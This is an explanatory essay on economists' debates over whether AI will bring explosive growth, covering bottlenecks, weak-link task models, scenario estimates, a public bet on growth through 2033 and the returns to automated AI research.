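For that to happen, people would have to want over a hundred times as much of what these companies make, without prices collapsing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of software, which accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Even if AI made all of it free, the gain would be welcome but limited. The new companies would also need land, electricity and building permits from the old economy.

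### What holds AI back as it improves

Cowen expects the remaining limits to matter more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the supply of new medicines still depends on how many the Food and Drug Administration can approve. Companies could choose their best candidates to submit, so the extra ideas would help, but by much less than tenfold. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* quotes his list of other possible limits, including energy, data, human stupidity and sluggish institutions.

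Cowen takes the argument further with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the weakest member of a team determines how well the whole team does. His example is a basketball team whose opponents keep attacking its worst defender. He expects that people will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI systems, and that most of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste.

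The O-ring argument depends on people staying on the team. An AI system that can complete a whole project alone has no human colleague to hold it back, and Cowen himself makes an exception for some specialised calculations. AI could also do much of the work of adoption, such as converting a hospital's old records, rewriting its software, teaching the nurses to use the new system and preparing the forms for the regulator. That would shorten any delay caused by a lack of skilled labour, but it would do little about people with the power to refuse, such as a hospital board, a union or a planning committee.

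Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, replied that a farmer in 2000 BC could have used the same argument about bottlenecks to rule out modern growth of 2% a year. Cowen said he would have told the farmer that it was going to take a long time (exchange quoted on the blog Assistant Village Idiot, 2025). So he doesn't deny that bottlenecks eventually give way, but he disagrees with Patel about how long that takes.

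Cowen finds a rough test of his view in the development of Korea, China and India, which has brought an enormous number of educated people into the world economy, including many potential researchers. Yet average American growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently, a point Cowen credits to the economist Garett Jones.

This is evidence against the view that more brainpower quickly raises measured growth. It is weaker evidence against the ideas feedback loop, because that theory predicts only steady growth from a steadily growing number of researchers. American growth might also have fallen further without Asia's researchers. The forecasts of explosive growth assume that the number of researchers, counting AI systems, will rise far faster than any country could educate people. Asia's development was too gradual to test the effect of such a rise.

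Cowen also writes that American growth has stayed fairly close to 2% a year, even through the Great Depression and major wars. That is true of averages over decades but not of single years, since output fell by about 13% in 1932 and rose by about 19% in 1942. Cowen admits that he can't fully explain the stability of this long-run average, and he advises anyone else who can't to be wary of forecasts far from 2%.

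### Legal and social obstacles

Eli Dourado examined the obstacles sector by sector in his January 2023 essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. The internet changed daily life without doing much for productivity, and he thought AI might turn out the same way. Living standards can't rise dramatically unless large sectors such as housing, health care, energy and transport improve. In those sectors, he argued, the main obstacles are more legal and social than technical.

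Better AI would make it cheaper to design housing and discover drugs, but new flats and medicines would arrive only a little sooner. In housing, the clearest example, an AI architect might design a block of flats in an afternoon, but that is little help on a street zoned only for detached houses, where neighbours can object and the city can refuse permission. In health care, a company that discovers a drug in a week still has to find patients for its trials and wait to see whether they recover.

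AI could weaken some of these obstacles. A developer could use it to write better applications and appeal every refusal, but the neighbours could use the same AI to object. Political pressure is more promising, because a rule that blocks something very valuable gives many people a reason to campaign against it. But restrictions on building homes have survived for decades in many expensive cities, where the people who would gain from new homes often don't live there yet and can't vote.

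Dourado's argument is strongest for existing sectors that already have rules. It gives less guidance about products nobody has invented, which regulators may not have restricted yet. The argument also explains why many people in progress studies are enthusiastic about AI but still spend their careers on zoning reform.

### How long earlier technologies took

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, makes the historical case in *Big Tech Transitions Are Slow* (2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Someone who predicted then that engines would replace horses would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

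Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines. James Watt's more efficient engine went into commercial use in 1776, but steam did not overtake water power in American factories until about 1870. Electric motors spread faster. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, but by about 1920 they supplied more than half.

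At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Cowen also uses electricity as a precedent. He says it arguably took up to forty years to spread, and he expects AI to spread faster.

AI has some advantages over a motor. A company can start using it over the internet without rebuilding anything, and a capable system could help redesign the company. Two examples are also too few to show how long such transitions must take.

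The history also fits poorly with Cowen's estimate that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. If AI eventually doubled output and the change took forty years, it would add about 1.8 points a year. If the change took ten years, it would add about seven points a year. An extra half point a year would raise output by only about 22% over forty years. So a transition as slow as electrification would match Cowen's estimate only if the eventual gain from AI were fairly small. Crawford's history is good evidence against 30% growth in the near future, but it is compatible with growth well above 2.5%.

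### The Clancy–Besiroglu debate

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a probability of 65% and Clancy 10–20%. Both assumed AI that can do most or all of what people do, from running companies to designing experiments, so Clancy's doubts were not about whether AI could become that capable.

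Besiroglu based his argument on the ideas feedback loop, and added that some East Asian economies had grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries. Clancy replied that electricity, chemistry and computers had each transformed the material world without noticeably changing American growth from about 2% a year.

To explain why, Clancy described a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones. New technology requires many tasks, from developing theories to organising factories, and inventors can't skip any of them. Each task takes 1% more hours every year, because innovation keeps getting harder. Machines also take over 1% of the tasks every year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. If machines suddenly took over half the tasks, twice as many people could work on each remaining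 task, and growth would double to 4% for a while. Likewise, a tenfold increase in growth, to 20%, would require machines to take over 90% of the tasks at once.

Besiroglu thought Clancy underestimated how much machines could add while some tasks still needed people. He suggested that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might achieve as much as doubling all human labour, and that chip factories could supply that many. He thought Clancy's argument would hold only if AI permanently failed at a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more, or if automation took about a century. He also expected investors to spend most on automating whatever held growth back, because that would be most profitable.

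Clancy answered that investors have always had that incentive. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who once did calculations by hand. Wages and research spending rose, but growth didn't. Besiroglu argued that this was because each earlier machine did a narrow job and required expensive changes around it, while a general AI system could take over many jobs at once. Companies can also buy computing power much faster than they can train engineers. He said the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade. (That makes a millionfold increase, although both debaters put it at 100 million.) Clancy noted that this increase had not yet raised growth. But AI had automated very little by 2023, so this is weak evidence about how systems that can do most jobs would affect growth.

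Clancy argued that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI down. Robots may be hard to build. An AI system that has to learn a trade by practising it may take as long as a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Audiences still go to concerts although they can hear better performances at home. Doctors, plumbers and architects need licences, and in America car manufacturers usually have to sell through dealers. Some intelligence would also go into contests that leave society no richer, such as rival advertising campaigns or patent fights.

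Besiroglu had an answer to most of these. Researchers could launch many rockets at once instead of waiting a year between attempts, and simulations could replace some experiments. A shortage of some material would matter only if the economy couldn't do without it, had no substitute and couldn't greatly expand the supply. He was less sure about regulation. The cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that cost $100 million would cost about $10,000 a decade later, and effective restrictions might require unprecedented surveillance. This argument applies to bans on AI and leaves open how an AI system would get a medical licence.

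By the end, Besiroglu and Clancy agreed on more than their percentages suggest. Both thought explosive growth would require automation to become much faster or practically complete, and neither thought anyone should be certain. Besiroglu closed with a range of 25–75%. Clancy still thought his opponent's answers were too speculative, because they relied on parallel experiments, good simulations and favourable politics, none of which might materialise. He also stressed that different bottlenecks would slow different sectors, so no single one had to stop explosive growth on its own. If a few sectors did grow much faster than the rest, their products would become cheap and count for little in GDP.

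Clancy said he doubts both growth models and AI because he doesn't believe intelligence alone can work out what will happen in situations with little data. If people can't reason their way to a forecast of a world transformed by AI, he suggested, a much more intelligent machine may have less power to transform the world than both optimists and pessimists expect. Anyone who agrees has reason to lower both their growth forecast and their estimate of AI's dangers.

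Clancy returned to the dispute three years later in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) and found people still using the same arguments. He concluded that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience almost entirely unrelated to AI.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

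Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026, when AI's abilities were much harder to dismiss, and their doubts are not about the technology. They accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth, and that an ordinary textbook model can produce it once capital replaces labour. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so a person could agree with them and still accept Davidson's probabilities for explosive growth this century.

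In their view, such growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. First, automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Cowen and Crawford point out that an AI system that can do a job in a laboratory adds nothing to GDP until employers use it. Potlogea and Ho's simulation left out this delay.

People also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. Otherwise the Baumol effect shifts spending towards goods and services that still need people or scarce materials. Moll and Imas give messy jobs, relational goods and physical inputs as examples. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a new book by three economists who argue that the messiest jobs are more likely to survive AI than the hardest ones. A site manager, for example, might spend a morning calming an angry neighbour, finding a missing delivery and deciding whether the ground is too wet to pour concrete.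 Relational goods are those that people value partly because a person provides them, such as a live concert. As for physical inputs, Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land.

Moll and Imas overstate this assumption when they say that no such goods may exist at all. At an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, the fourfold rise in the clothing and nursing economy would allow more than 14 years of 10% growth if clothing were automated at the right pace. People can therefore keep some jobs for the whole period without ruling out double-digit growth, as long as those jobs don't account for too large a share of spending at the start.

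Someone also has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. If AI takes over many jobs, workers may have less to spend. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The lost wages become income for the owners of companies and machines, but those owners have to spend or invest the money to sustain demand. The effect on growth can be large. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth takes one rate or the other depending on how saving responds.

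A further assumption is that AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. An AI system that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it, and an attack that shut down payments or electricity would reduce output directly. Companies that feared such attacks might also deny AI access to their most important systems. This complicates the idea that people with low growth forecasts worry less about AI, since someone could expect modest growth partly because they think AI is dangerous.

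The last condition is that AI automates research and development and makes technology advance explosively, though a decade of double-digit growth may not need this. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a rapid increase in the number of digital workers might be enough, and the textbook model that Moll and Imas describe relies on machines replacing labour. Faster research would make the boom larger and help it last.

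The five are related. AI that could automate most of the economy quickly would probably also be good at research, and high profits would encourage investment. Some connections work against growth, since very capable AI might also make serious cyberattacks more likely. If the five were unrelated and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all would hold would be about 17%. Because they are related, the length of the list doesn't by itself make double-digit growth extremely unlikely, though the list is a useful guide to what could go wrong.

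Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect too much because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings, where AI is changing everything, to the rest of the economy. That is plausible, but economists could also be extrapolating from their surroundings and expecting too little, since many of them work in universities, which change slowly.

### The bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026 Moll bet $40,000 of his own money on this view against $10,000 from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. Imas is not a party to the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even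 if official statistics later include AI systems in the population. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen also bet $25,000 each on fast growth at the same odds, against $200,000 from Andrew Ho. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the disagreement genuine and important and sided with Moll.

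At four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the probability above 20%, and Moll's side to anyone who puts it below. The stakes are adjusted for inflation but not for income growth, so the winnings would matter less in an economy that had just become much richer. MacAskill might therefore want a probability somewhat above 20% before accepting.

The American economy last grew as fast as the bet's threshold when the country mobilised for the Second World War. If GDP per person grew by 12% a year from 2028 to 2033, Moll would win the bet even though growth would be far above the 4–5% that he and Imas consider reasonable, and even further above Cowen's 2.5%.

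## Do the tasks AI cannot do hold back the whole economy?

Cowen's weak basketball player and Clancy's billion little bottlenecks both illustrate the idea that the tasks AI can't do will limit total output, however well it does the rest. Economists who have modeled this idea get results ranging from less than 1% of extra output over ten years to infinite income before 2060. Most of that range comes from a few inputs, which anyone can change to recalculate the results.

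### Four numbers multiplied together

Suppose a country spends 1% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper. The country saves 0.1% of GDP, which it can use to produce something else, so its productivity rises by about 0.1%. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, and Acemoglu applied it to all the work that AI might do over ten years. According to the MIT Stone Center, he assumed that tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, that firms can profitably automate 23% of them, and that AI cuts costs on those by 27%. He multiplied these three figures together, then by labour's share of the value these tasks add, 53.5%, because the savings come out of labour costs.

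0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and get 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. Their exposed share is three times Acemoglu's, their profitable share about twice his, and their cost saving one and a half times his. Multiplied together, these gaps produce a tenfold difference.

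The formula is accurate only for small changes. If AI did every task for nothing, the first three inputs would all be 100%, and the formula would give a total gain of 53.5%, or about 4.4% a year for a decade. That is too low for an economy in which labour is free. The formula fails here because it weights each saving by what people spent on the task before AI, and large savings change what people spend. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore reasonable for AI of modest ability and reach, but it is of little use for judging AI that could do most jobs, which is what Davidson and Besiroglu have in mind.

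### How easily one task makes up for another

For large changes, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution. In the clothing and nursing economy it was zero, because households wanted the two in fixed proportions. At 0.5, output behaves exactly like the average speed of a journey. Suppose a commuter spends an hour on a train and then an hour walking. A train ten times as fast cuts the journey from 120 minutes to 66. A train that takes no time cuts it to 60, which doubles the average speed, and any further gain requires walking faster. Similarly, if half of an economy's spending goes on tasks that become free, its output doubles, and any further growth has to come from the other tasks.

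More generally, if tasks with a share *s* of spending become free and nothing else changes, then at an elasticity of 0.5

output after ÷ output before = 1/(1 − *s*)

This frees up the people who used to do those tasks. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour. Output then rises by that factor again, to 1/(1 − *s*)² times its original level.

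| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output if nothing else changes (before = 1) | Output if the workers move | Extra growth per year if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.5–7% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 12–26% |

The hundredfold rise in the bottom row is Erdil and Besiroglu's example. If that rise took twenty years, growth would be close to explosive even though people would still do a tenth of all tasks. The existence of a ceiling is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of a few decades of very fast growth. A better objection would be that the ceiling is low, or that the economy will take a century to reach it.

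The ceiling is sensitive to the elasticity, σ (sigma). The exponent on 1/(1 − *s*) is σ/(1 − σ) if the workers stay idle and 1/(1 − σ) if they move. Freeing 90% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 10 or 100, respectively, when σ is 0.5, but by 2.7 or 27 when σ is 0.3.

Computers provide some evidence that the value is below one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculations to run. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising as it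 became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. One review of the literature finds an elasticity of 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because a firm can also respond to high wages by automating another task. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3. The case for a value below one is good, but the case for 0.3 over 0.5 is much weaker, and the choice changes the results a great deal.

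Jones and Tonetti show this with two extreme examples. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would add 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 1% at 0.3. In the second example, AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and they assume this work accounts for half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. Output rises by a little under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and it more than triples at 0.75.

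In these examples, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all took up manual work and did it as well as everyone else, the labour available for manual tasks would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same model would then give a gain of about 48%. In a later article, which Conversable Economist summarises, Jones raises cognitive labour's share to half of all inputs and still gets a gain of only 19%. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

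### What machines have taken over since 1950

Economists had studied weak links in automation for some time before AI systems could write software. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their theory, which Clancy used in his debate with Besiroglu, a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold growth down, but growth can also explode if machines take over the production of both goods and ideas. Choosing between these outcomes requires knowing how quickly machines have been taking over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti tried to measure.

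In their model, the economy has a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. New technology changes how people do a task, not which tasks exist. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Productivity can rise because machines or people improve, or for other reasons, such as better products.

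Automating a task therefore adds nothing to growth at first. A building owner replaces a lift operator when an automatic lift costs the same as the operator's wage, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later because the lift, unlike the operator, gets better and cheaper every year. Economies grow by moving tasks from people to machines that improve faster.

To measure this process, Jones and Tonetti make the key assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. They justify it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines. Humans evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to solve equations. The assumption is plausible but has exceptions. For example, driving comes easily to most adults but has taken engineers decades to automate.

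They also needed to know how many tasks machines were doing in each decade, which no statistical office records. To estimate this, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it first listed the essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today and that a person could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates. For American private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These figures imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

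Official data imply that labour became about 2.3% more effective each year. When machines take over some tasks, workers can spend more time on each of the others, which makes labour look more productive even if nobody has got better at anything. At an elasticity of 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year accounts for about 2.4 points of growth in this way. That leaves about minus 0.1% a year for improvements in people and everything else combined. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did.

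The official data already exclude the effect of better education, which makes it less surprising that people haven't improved since 1950. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a graduate today, without a computer, could write an essay or invert a matrix much better than a graduate could in 1950. The answer is probably no.

Finally, they calculated what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the third of tasks they already did. But those tasks would have become so cheap that their share of income would have dropped almost to zero (the actual figure was 42% in 2023), and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. For individual industries, they assumed automation stopped in 1987 instead. The car industry would have lost 57% of its productivity growth, retail and software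 50%, and the computer industry 20%.

With an elasticity of 0.1, the 87% falls to 57%, which is still most of the growth. With 0.5, it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The 87% also depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the speed of automation. If ChatGPT overstated that speed by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the measurement "heroic", and in January they described it as the key weak link in their own results. The January version attributed essentially all growth to automation. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar they gave in February, reports about half.

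If the finding is right, it weakens Clancy's argument that AI may not speed up growth because electricity and computers didn't. In Jones and Tonetti's account, growth would have almost stopped without a steady supply of such inventions. That would make automation the source of past growth, which suggests that much faster automation would bring much faster growth.

### Two simulations of the future

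Jones and Tonetti's model combines weak links with the ideas feedback loop, in which better machines take over more tasks and the extra output pays for more research. They then ran it forward in time under two assumptions about AI.

In one simulation, AI continues past trends in American business, so machines keep gaining on people by 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth speeds up, but only to about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060, 40 years after the simulation starts, is 13% higher than if the growth rate had stayed constant. Cowen's extra half a percentage point of annual growth would raise income by about 22% over 40 years, so the gain in this simulation is even smaller than his.

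In the other case, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In updated slides from May 2026, Charles Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, and puts growth at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. His figures for the slow case barely changed, with growth of about 2.6% in 2060.

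The dates in the fast case shouldn't be taken literally, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, about twice the current American rate. It shows that weak links could delay an explosion for roughly 40 years after the whole economy began to improve as quickly as computers have.

Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last few tasks. In one case machines eventually do everything, in another people keep 3% of tasks forever, and in the third the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Tasks that people may keep for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten. If people keep 3% forever, growth eventually sinks to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves get better. But in the slow simulation, the three paths look the same for 75 years. On these numbers, the speed of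 automation matters far more for anyone alive today than what machines will never be able to do, which is the subject of much of the argument about AI.

In the model, one number measures the strength of the feedback, and growth accelerates without limit if that number is above one. It is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow case, where growth still eventually climbs to 19% a year, but very gradually. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for estimating this number from the speed of automation and the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the shortcut gives about 1.3, enough for an eventual explosion even if AI only continues past trends. The slow case is therefore close to the threshold, and it supports a forecast of modest growth for the next few decades but not for the next few centuries.

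In February, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) shared the work with readers of Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The model gives progress economists who adopt it a well-argued case that explosive growth will be delayed, but it also has growth exploding once machines have taken over the last weak links.

### Machines that could do any job

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor responding to a talk by Jones, largely accepts this framework but rejects the numbers. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. They differ on the speed of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated from a period when each machine did a narrow job. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others.

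People still do about 19% of tasks, by ChatGPT's count. Historically, machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, they would need about 40 years to automate half of what people still do. At 4%, the rate in the computer industry, they would need 17. To leave people with only 1% of all tasks within ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, about fifteen times the historical rate. Bayesian Investor expects even faster automation, with AI outperforming people by about 2030 at whichever physical and mental tasks the economy needs.

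The post's evidence for mental work is the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research group METR. Its case for physical work rests mainly on the claim that robots now learn well enough to need only more data, more computing power and fairly ordinary engineering. This may be right, but it is the weakest part of the argument. Even if a robot could rewire an old house in 2030, it would still have to be cheap enough for electricians to buy, and factories would have to build millions of them. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed the American military's desert race in 2005.

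Bayesian Investor also argues that some human tasks, such as dementia care and professional sport, may survive without slowing growth, because nobody needs them to build more factories or rockets. Factories could indeed multiply without them, but households would still want care, and the Baumol effect would raise its share of spending. An industrial boom could therefore continue for a long time while GDP grew more slowly than industry.

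Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model assumes that discoveries improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Clancy's reply to Besiroglu partly answers this, because if companies have always had that incentive, the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The reply is less convincing if AI makes it much easier to act on the incentive, and we can't tell from history whether it will.

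Coey adds that the model doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI, and that the difficulty of research may change when scientists use AI to search the literature and choose experiments. He would also count digital workers as a separate kind of labour, which companies could expand by investing in it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine that can do a task replaces the person completely, so digital workers aren't excluded, but such machines arrive only as fast as the general stock of ideas allows. Coey concedes that his extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, and he offers no growth rate of his own.

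Economists estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of firms whose machines could do some tasks but not others. A low value is therefore good evidence that such machines can't raise output without limit, but almost no evidence about machines that can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, once machines take over the last human task, output depends only on the number and quality of machines, so a shortage of labour no longer limits it.

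People who expect fast growth can make a similar mistake. In a 2025 essay, Barnett argued that if remote work can easily replace work on site, a vast supply of AI remote workers could greatly increase total output. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an economy-wide average of how easily the two substitute for each other today can't show whether a bottleneck exists. Companies may have easily replaced many meetings with video calls, for example, but still have no way to repair a roof remotely. The average could be high despite a few tasks like that, which might not limit output until everything else had become plentiful.

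### Three scenarios from one model

The Anthropic Institute scenarios apply one set of equations to very different views of AI, which helps to separate these disagreements. Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, begin with roughly the same multiplication as Acemoglu. They multiply the share of the economy's labour tasks that AI affects by how often people use it for those tasks and by how much cheaper it makes the work each time. The table compares their inputs for 2030 with the two earlier estimates, using figures from the MIT Stone Center, with the savings converted to percentages. The definitions differ slightly. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, measures exposed tasks as a share of GDP, for instance, and looks ten years ahead rather than six.

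| | Tasks that AI affects | Share of them that AI performs | Cost saving | TFP gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Modest scenario | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.12 |
| Substantial scenario | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Extreme scenario | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.10 |

By 2030, GDP is growing by 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. These rates are much higher than one would expect from the TFP gains alone, because AI's use grows fastest towards the end of the period and companies also invest in the computers and other equipment that take over people's tasks. In the extreme scenario, TFP ends up 13.4% higher than it would have been without AI, while GDP is 32% higher.

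All three scenarios use an elasticity of 0.5, so different assumptions about weak links can't explain why their results diverge. Weak links also don't reduce the totals much. In the extreme scenario, simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, while the full model, which accounts for how tasks depend on one another, gives 13.4%. AI performs only 30% of labour's tasks by then (60% of the affected half), so a shortage of human work does not yet severely limit output.

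The shortage does affect pay. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over office work but leaves nursing, building and repairs to people, because the model does not include robots. Wages in those other occupations are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, and wages in office work are 11.5% lower. If office workers could retrain instantly, both groups would earn the same. But in the model they have to search for new jobs, and many are unemployed for a time, so the economy does not get the full benefit of their move.

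Korinek and colleagues' scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. The scenarios have AI's effect on research adding well under 1% to labour productivity by then, though they omit some of the feedback that could make the effect larger. They therefore can't show who is right about the 2040s, when Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to be holding back the economy and Bayesian Investor expects robots to have transformed it.

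For the years up to 2030, the disagreement is over the model's inputs. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks that AI affects rises two and a half times, the share of those tasks that it performs triples, and the saving, measured on the model's logarithmic scale, rises by a factor of 2.7. Together, these differences make the TFP gain about 20 times as large. Adoption matters at least as much as ability. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, the TFP gain over six years would be 4.8% instead of 14.4%. Someone who believes nearly everything that AI insiders say about the technology but shares Cowen's doubts about how quickly people will use it could therefore expect a gain of about 0.8 percentage points a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

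## Can automated research make growth accelerate?

Growth stays modest in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations and explodes in the other because machines improve at different speeds in the two. AI companies hope to speed up this improvement by having AI do the research that produces better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that this could squeeze years of AI progress into months or less. Their coauthors include Davidson, Korinek and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

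People often conflate the claim that AI research will speed up with the claim that the whole economy will follow. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, and someone can accept it while sharing Cowen's view of growth.

### From better software to more researchers

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the explosion might not happen. Whether it does depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work.

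Economists measure the returns to research effort with a parameter called *r*, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For AI software, output means efficiency, or how much work a company gets from the same chips.

Suppose a company has fully automated its research and its number of chips is fixed. In the first year, its AI systems do as much research as everyone in the field had done before, doubling the cumulative total. If *r* is 2, that year's work makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers can do it in half a year. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises by 41% in the first year, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years.

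| *r* | Years for the first doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth | Efficiency at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 256 |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below one. (For simplicity, the company in the table upgrades its AI researchers only at the end of each doubling.)

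This is the ratio λ/φ from the ideas feedback loop, applied to a single field. Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.32 for the American economy. If it were that low for AI software, software improvements alone would fall far short of keeping research accelerating. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI software being much easier to keep improving than the economy as a whole.

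### Estimates of *r*

It may well be. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues use, found central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Roughly speaking, they compared how fast software in each subfield became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published papers. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while the number of authors doubled, *r* would be about 1.6.

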